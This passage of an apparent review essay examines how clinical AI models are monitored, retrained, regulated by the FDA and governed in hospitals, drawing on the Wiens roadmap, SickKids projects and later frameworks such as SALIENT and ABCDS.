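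VITAL-MD departs from the roadmap in one respect, as no patients helped design it. The ethics boards also waived individual consent. Recruitment ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect the first results in 2027. An earlier, non-randomised trial linked DeepCARS to a 35% reduction in hospital deaths, and the new results should help show how large such an effect is in a randomised trial.

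### Monitoring and retraining

The roadmap has only a few sentences on maintenance. Wiens and colleagues recommend frequent monitoring and central resources for keeping models safe, but they don't explain what to measure or when to retrain.

The kidney model shows that how soon a hospital detects a failure depends on what it monitors. The model predicts surgery, which may come months after the scan, so a hospital that waited for outcomes would learn about a failure far too late. It could have noticed this failure much sooner by counting how many kidneys the model flagged. At the sensitivity and specificity measured in the original test, the model should have flagged about four in ten, but it flagged all of them. Checking the format of incoming files would have revealed the problem even sooner.

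But a hospital can't treat every change in its data as an emergency. The drop in the children's age was statistically significant but turned out to matter very little. Hospitals need to detect harmful dataset shift, meaning a change that makes the predictions worse. A simple statistical comparison of old and new patients doesn't distinguish it from harmless shift.

Monitoring gets harder once staff act on a model's predictions, because their actions change the outcomes. In the Michigan figures for Epic's second sepsis model, 25 of every 188 flagged patients had sepsis. If the alerts led to early treatment that stopped 10 of those 25 from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, the hospital's records would show only 15 correct flags. The model's positive predictive value would seem to drop from 13% to 8%, even though its alerts had helped prevent 10 cases.

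Retraining on those records could harm patients. The ten patients whom the alerts saved now count as patients without sepsis, so the new model underestimates the danger of their symptoms. It gives the next patient with those symptoms a lower score, and the warning may come too late or not at all. The kidney model could become biased in the opposite direction, since surgeons who trust a high score may operate more often, which produces labels that agree with the score. A hospital can limit both effects by recording which predictions staff saw and what they did next, or by withholding the output for a random sample of patients where that is ethical. Goldenberg has since co-authored research with Adam and colleagues on models that degrade when retrained on data they have influenced, and with Subasri and colleagues on detecting harmful data shifts.

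Moving a model to a different hospital can hurt its performance as much as the passage of time. Kim and colleagues cite a commercial AI device from Pacmed that had regulatory clearance in Europe, but its performance fell so severely at an independent site that it needed retraining.

### When decision support is a medical device

In the roadmap's seventh step, on getting to market, Wiens and colleagues advise developers to learn early which rules apply in the country where they want to sell, because those rules affect what a product may show users and how developers may update it. The product may never reach patients if investors can't see a legal way to bring it to market.

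Their example is the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Under a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
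3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Wiens and colleagues considered the first and last conditions the most important. The conditions haven't changed since 2019, but the FDA now interprets them differently. The agency issued final guidance in September 2022 and replaced it in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is not legally binding, but it has enough examples to classify most of the models discussed so far.

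The kidney model would be a device in the United States because it analyses ultrasound images. A sepsis alarm is also a device, and the FDA lists it by name. It fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output instead of options to consider, and the fourth because it supports an urgent decision. In the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain that people tend to over-rely on automated suggestions, and more so when they have no time to consider anything else. A good on-screen explanation therefore may not exempt a sepsis alarm from regulation, which qualifies the roadmap's remark that regulators may prefer models that can explain their predictions.

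The main relaxation in 2026 is for software that gives a single recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One example is a program that estimates the risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA will regulate it. By the same distinction, FDA would regulate a product like DeepCARS.

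Software that gives recommendations to patients or their families is also a device. The roadmap includes both groups among the users of a clinical model, so a team that follows it and builds a version for parents may need a different legal route for that version than for the one doctors use.

Early advice can also go out of date. In a law firm's blog post, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. If a developer relies on the agency's promise not to enforce a rule, the agency could also withdraw that promise without asking for comment.

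### Updates to an approved model

Manufacturers normally have to go back to FDA before making a significant change to a device, a requirement poorly suited to software that improves by retraining. When Wiens and colleagues wrote, the agency had just proposed a solution in an April 2019 discussion paper. Congress put the idea into law in December 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to use it.

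The manufacturer submits the device with a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, the methods and pass marks it will use to test them, and their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan can cover models that update automatically. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current version, keeps the same three parts. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission.

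A plan of this kind suits foreseeable changes. The SickKids team could have planned to retrain the kidney model on each new year of scans and to release the result only if sensitivity stayed above 90%. Planning for the change from JPEG to PNG would have been much harder, because nobody had thought of it. The plan also doesn't remove the feedback problem, because a retrained model can repeat the old one's mistakes and still pass if the test data come from hospitals where staff already follow the model.

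Other parts of the rules are unfinished. The FDA hopes to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, the subject of a discussion paper it issued in August (FDA, 2026).

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports in *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* that he thinks the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. All three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

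### SickKids in 2025 and 2026

SickKids also builds models of this kind, though under Canadian law, and Goldenberg now has a formal role in deciding which of them reach patients. The hospital lists her and Devin Singh as co-leads of its AI Service, which helps staff develop AI systems and assesses and monitors them. Under hospital policy, the service must assess every system meant for clinical care, clinical operations or business operations before anyone uses it, including products from outside companies. The service therefore assesses some tools that it helped develop, so its impartiality depends heavily on how it separates those two jobs.

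SickKids' *PREDICT* describes a programme that takes clinicians' ideas for models through development and a silent trial to routine care. One of its models predicts which children with cancer are likely to vomit, a common side effect of treatment that can stop a child from eating and lead to a hospital stay. The hospital publicised this model in March 2026 under the title *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer*.

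The model is past the silent stage, but it is too early to be confident that using it prevents vomiting. CenterWatch's trial listing, *Vomiting Prevention in Children With Cancer*, describes a study of care based on the model's predictions, with 1,332 children admitted to the cancer service. The study began in March 2025 and should finish in March 2027. All the children are in a single treatment group, so the researchers will need to compare them with earlier patients or some other outside group. If vomiting declines, better drugs or a different mix of patients could be part of the reason. VITAL-MD's design reduces this weakness of before-and-after studies.

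In June 2026 SickKids announced another in-house model, which identifies children who could benefit from a genetic test that helps doctors choose a drug and its dose. The hospital's *AI model helps kids get the right medication sooner* describes the model as already helping patients. The hospital could test whether children get the right medication sooner by comparing how long they wait for it with and without the model. Until it publishes such a comparison, the announcement is evidence that the model is in use, but not that children are better off.

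## How reviews and governance frameworks have used the paper, 2020 to 2026

The SickKids kidney team cited the roadmap but took the stages of its trial from other papers. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022) used the roadmap even less. Their article, *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, describes how the University of Wisconsin's hospitals decide which AI tools to use. It cites the roadmap only once, as an example of work on developing such tools responsibly.

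In *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023) reviewed guidance on making health data represent all the patients a tool will serve. After screening 10,646 records and following up reference lists, they kept 30, including the roadmap and the twenty questions by Vollmer and colleagues. They summarise the roadmap in one sentence that lists the topics of its steps. Ghassemi and Heller co-wrote both the roadmap and this review, so the roadmap's inclusion is weak evidence that outsiders found it useful.

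### SALIENT, a framework partly built from earlier ones

Van der Vegt, Scott and colleagues (2023) made much fuller use of the roadmap in *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI*. The Australian group wanted hospitals to have a fixed sequence of tests for AI, like the one for new drugs, and called the resulting framework SALIENT.

They built its core without the roadmap, starting from a 1994 scheme for taking medical software from the laboratory to the clinic. They matched this scheme with three reporting standards, which tell researchers what to disclose about a study, and arrived at five stages: defining the problem, testing on past records, a silent trial, a small live trial, and a large trial or full launch. Within these stages, a hospital works on four components: the model, its data supply, the screen staff see, and the clinical workflow.

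Van der Vegt and colleagues filled in the stages by turning items from reporting standards into tasks. For instance, researchers following one standard are asked to describe how they handled missing data. Van der Vegt's team made handling missing data a task and assigned it to the data supply in the second and third stages. If a standard mentioned a task only for a late stage but a hospital would need to do it sooner, the team copied it to an earlier stage. They did this with capturing live data, since a silent trial can't run without it.

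They then searched five databases up to November 2022 for anything they had missed, screened 2,652 abstracts and kept 20 frameworks. Half of these covered a particular specialty or concern, such as cancer care or ethics. They classed five of the ten general frameworks as organised by theme and the other five, including the roadmap, as organised by stage. Only one other framework dated from 2019, a Canadian one based on meetings with experts from four hospitals.

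Van der Vegt and colleagues broke the 20 frameworks into 247 pieces and compared each with their draft. The draft fully covered 92 pieces, partly covered 98 and missed 57. To fill the gaps, they added 16 tasks and five themes that apply at every stage: managing change, governance, law, ethics, and quality and safety.

They cite the roadmap for several of these additions:

- involving everyone with a stake, including patients, ethicists and social scientists
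- preparing data for training and validation
- validating the model on outside data
- protecting privacy and checking that the model treats groups of patients fairly
- watching for dataset shift after launch

Whenever SALIENT cites the roadmap, it also cites at least one other framework for the same point. SALIENT would therefore probably be much the same if the roadmap had never existed, although some of the other frameworks might be different.

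One of these is by Mark Sendak and colleagues. Their 2020 article on bringing a sepsis model into routine care has a three-stage framework, which van der Vegt and colleagues trace to the roadmap, one other earlier model and the Sendak group's own experience. Its link to the roadmap is clearer than SALIENT's, but Sendak also co-wrote the roadmap.

Van der Vegt and colleagues also list the roadmap among five frameworks with no stated method, which is fair because Wiens and colleagues mention their workshop but not how they got from its discussions to seven steps. Eight of the 20 frameworks drew on literature reviews and four on a formal process for reaching consensus, so readers can at least see where the advice came from. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, reviewed 32 frameworks.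 Four came from government organisations such as the FDA and the UK's health department, and none of those four included an explanation of how it was developed either.

SALIENT has a stated method, but there is still little evidence that it helps anyone. In a companion study, its developers compared it with published accounts of hospitals introducing sepsis models, and found that it covered every stage and component those hospitals reported. They leave the question of whether hospitals that follow it will do better to later work.

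### Three governance domains out of seven

Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) scored the roadmap in a later review, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*. They searched for broad guidance on using AI in health care published between 2019 and 2024, found 2,110 articles, and read the 260 that were in selected journals. They report 35 frameworks in the abstract but 29 documents in the text and table.

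They sorted the recommendations into seven domains: organisational structure, problem formulation, evaluation of outside products, model development, validation, deployment, and monitoring. The two frameworks that covered all seven were OPTICA, a detailed assessment tool, and ABCDS, Duke University's process for overseeing algorithms that support clinical decisions. Guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covered six.

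| Framework | Domains credited, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| ABCDS (Duke) | 7 |
| OPTICA | 7 |
| Coalition for Health AI and Joint Commission | 6 |
| The roadmap | 3 |
| *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen and colleagues) | 3 |
| SALIENT | 1 |

These scores are hard to take at face value. SALIENT has tasks for defining the problem, developing and validating the model, fitting it into clinical work and monitoring it, yet it gets one point. The roadmap also gives advice in at least five of the domains, since it covers the choice of problem, training data and labels, evaluation, silent trials and monitoring. Hussein and colleagues may have required more detail before giving credit, and the roadmap's few sentences on monitoring would not meet a strict standard. But they don't explain how much detail they required, and they are not always consistent. Their text lists a risk framework from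 NIST, the US standards institute, among seven documents covering at least six domains, but their table credits it with five.

The general direction of the result is more believable than the exact number. The roadmap gives the least detail on organisational structure (who in a hospital selects AI tools and is accountable for them) and on how to judge a product built elsewhere. Most of the field shares the second weakness, since only six of the 29 documents covered outside products.

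### From one project team to a whole hospital

The roadmap has little on these subjects because Wiens and colleagues wrote mainly for a team that has an idea for a model and wants to bring it safely to patients. A hospital may have dozens of models, many of them bought and some included in larger products. It needs to know which models it has, who approved them and who can switch them off.

Duke's ABCDS process takes a model through four phases: development, silent evaluation, evaluation of its effect on care, and general use. The model must pass a checkpoint before moving to the next phase. Duke's health system had put 52 models under this process by the time its developers described it in 2022. The order of the phases is close to the roadmap's advice to run a model silently and then study whether it helps. The important difference is that a project team at Duke doesn't decide for itself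 whether its model has passed.

Liao and colleagues report that the University of Wisconsin's hospitals first set up a separate working group for each model, with doctors, nurses, data scientists, ethicists and others as needed. These groups resembled the teams that the roadmap recommends, and they were good at scrutinising a single tool. But after several launches, nobody had an overview of all the models in use, and standards could differ between groups. The hospitals therefore created a central committee, which also included a law professor and staff responsible for equity.

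Anyone who wants to introduce a model now fills in the first part of a form and brings it to the committee. If the committee is interested, it appoints a subcommittee to complete the form, and the model can't be approved until the form is complete. Every model must be tested on the hospitals' own data, even if a vendor has tested it elsewhere. The subcommittee keeps meeting after the model launches.

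By August 2022 the committee had overseen the launch of ten models and the retirement of two, and had turned down one before it reached patients. One of the retired models predicted crowded days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra doctor. It worked, but patient numbers rose and the hospital hired more staff for every day, so the predictions no longer changed anything. A hospital has reason to plan for a model's retirement because somebody has to monitor every tool it keeps, but a team whose project is to launch the model has little reason to do so.

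Central oversight has gaps too. Liao and colleagues admit that the committee may not hear about a model sold as part of a broader product rather than as an algorithm. They also judge their system a success mainly by what the committee has done, without comparing patients' outcomes before and after it was set up.

Few small hospitals could copy either arrangement. Hussein and colleagues therefore propose a five-level scale, on which a hospital's overall level is that of its weakest domain. A hospital with a strong committee and careful validation but no live monitoring stays at level 2. A hospital at level 1 builds nothing and relies on vendors' claims and certifications, with only basic tests of its own. Epic's first sepsis model shows the risk of stopping there, since it did much worse in outside tests than the company had reported. Hussein and colleagues also note that most US hospitals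 use predictive models, but only two-thirds check them for accuracy and half for bias.

Similar advice in later guidance is not enough to show that the roadmap influenced it. The Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, for example, recommend multidisciplinary teams and continuous monitoring, as Wiens and colleagues did years earlier. But 17 of the 29 documents in the review address monitoring, and several groups could have arrived at it separately after seeing models fail.

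### Why do people neglect advice they already know?

Careful researchers knew much of the roadmap's advice before 2019. Statisticians had long warned against testing a model on data that overlaps with its training data, and it was already obvious that a prediction should be useful. One can fairly object that a list of good practices won't achieve much unless it addresses why people ignore them.

Balagopalan, Baldini and colleagues (2024) offer such a reason in *Machine learning for healthcare that matters*. They argue that the field rewards technical novelty more than benefit to patients. Building a new health dataset takes money, partners and years, while papers about datasets are rare at the main conferences. Researchers therefore keep using a few public datasets and studying the questions those can answer, such as who will die in hospital or how long patients will stay. Problems such as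 deaths in childbirth get less attention. The criticism is of the whole field, but it applies directly to the roadmap's first step. A young researcher who follows that step may spend a year talking to nurses and publish less than one who improves a benchmark.

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Physicians’ and Machine Learning Researchers’ Perspectives on Ethical Issues*, asked 10 machine learning researchers and 11 physicians open-ended questions about ethical problems in medical AI. Eighteen of the 21 brought up the choice of which problem to work on. One researcher admitted to being drawn to a question because it was "a really cool intellectual problem". The interviewees came from only six American universities, so the proportion is weak evidence about researchers elsewhere, but it suggests that the roadmap was right to start with the choice of problem.

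For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (2023), Nichol, Sankar and colleagues interviewed 40 people at 15 US organisations between July 2019 and July 2020, roughly the year after the roadmap came out. The developers could describe many of the dangers that Wiens and colleagues warn about, including biased data, models that fail in a new setting, and staff who tire of alarms, but they disagreed widely about whether preventing harm was their job. Some thought the clinician should catch errors, and some looked to regulation, though most knew little about the rules.

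Nichol and colleagues didn't ask about the roadmap, so their interviews can't show whether reading it would have helped. They do cite an experiment on similar guidance, in which researchers asked one group to consider a professional code of ethics for computing while making design decisions and found no observable effect compared with a control group. A code of ethics is vaguer than a warning about billing codes, so the experiment doesn't directly test the roadmap's approach, but it is a reason to doubt that publishing good advice changes much by itself.

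A good reply to at least part of the objection is that different people know different parts of good practice. A computer scientist who understands label leakage may still miss it in an order for vancomycin, and a doctor who knows the drug may never have heard of leakage. Putting both kinds of knowledge in four pages helps them work together, and the failures of Epic's first sepsis model suggest that this knowledge was less widely shared than the objection assumes. Wiens and colleagues also named people working in silos as a cause of the neglect, though they said little about why the silos last.

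Even so, frameworks have adopted this central remedy unevenly. Evans and colleagues found that nine of their 32 frameworks made no recommendation about involving health practitioners. None of the 32 suggested that practitioners help prepare the data or monitor the tool after it reached the market. This omission is strange because a nurse may be the only person who can explain why one ward orders a blood test for everybody.

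Advice is more likely to change behaviour if somebody can refuse a project that ignores it. In a survey by Arora and colleagues, 20 people who work with health data or medical AI generally favoured standards for datasets. They suggested making the standards a condition of research funding, publication, purchasing or regulatory approval, but disagreed on who should enforce them. Some feared that strict rules on diversity could take products away from groups who were already badly served. The committees at Duke and Wisconsin avoid part of this dispute because each has authority over its own hospitals. The roadmap gives such committees useful questions to ask, but it is much less useful to a researcher whose next job depends on publishing quickly.

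### Language models

Newer frameworks also have to cover large language models, which can summarise a patient's history or draft a reply to a patient. Wiens and colleagues wrote with predictive models in mind, and their preferred measures require a recorded outcome to compare with the model's output. A sepsis alert can be checked this way once the definition of sepsis is settled, but a drafted discharge letter is harder to assess because it can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an important allergy.

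*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies and proposed a governance framework with five dimensions: technical performance, clinical validity, equity, fit with the workflow, and governance. The roadmap's steps touch on all five, but these had become standard headings by 2026, so the overlap doesn't establish that Ferreira and Rosa used the roadmap.

Common automatic scores for generated text measure how closely it matches a reference text, and Ferreira and Rosa warn that they are poor at detecting clinical errors. Researchers who rely on these scores repeat the older mistake of relying on the AUC, using a convenient number instead of asking what matters to patients. Of the 78 studies, 52 used only benchmarks or past records, 9 tested a model in real clinical work, and 6 were controlled trials. Only 9 described any monitoring after launch.

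The roadmap's advice on silent trials carries over fairly easily to language models. A hospital could have a model draft letters for a month without sending them, while doctors write their own as usual, and then compare the two. Experts would have to check the drafts for invented facts and omissions, which takes far longer than counting the kidneys a model has flagged.
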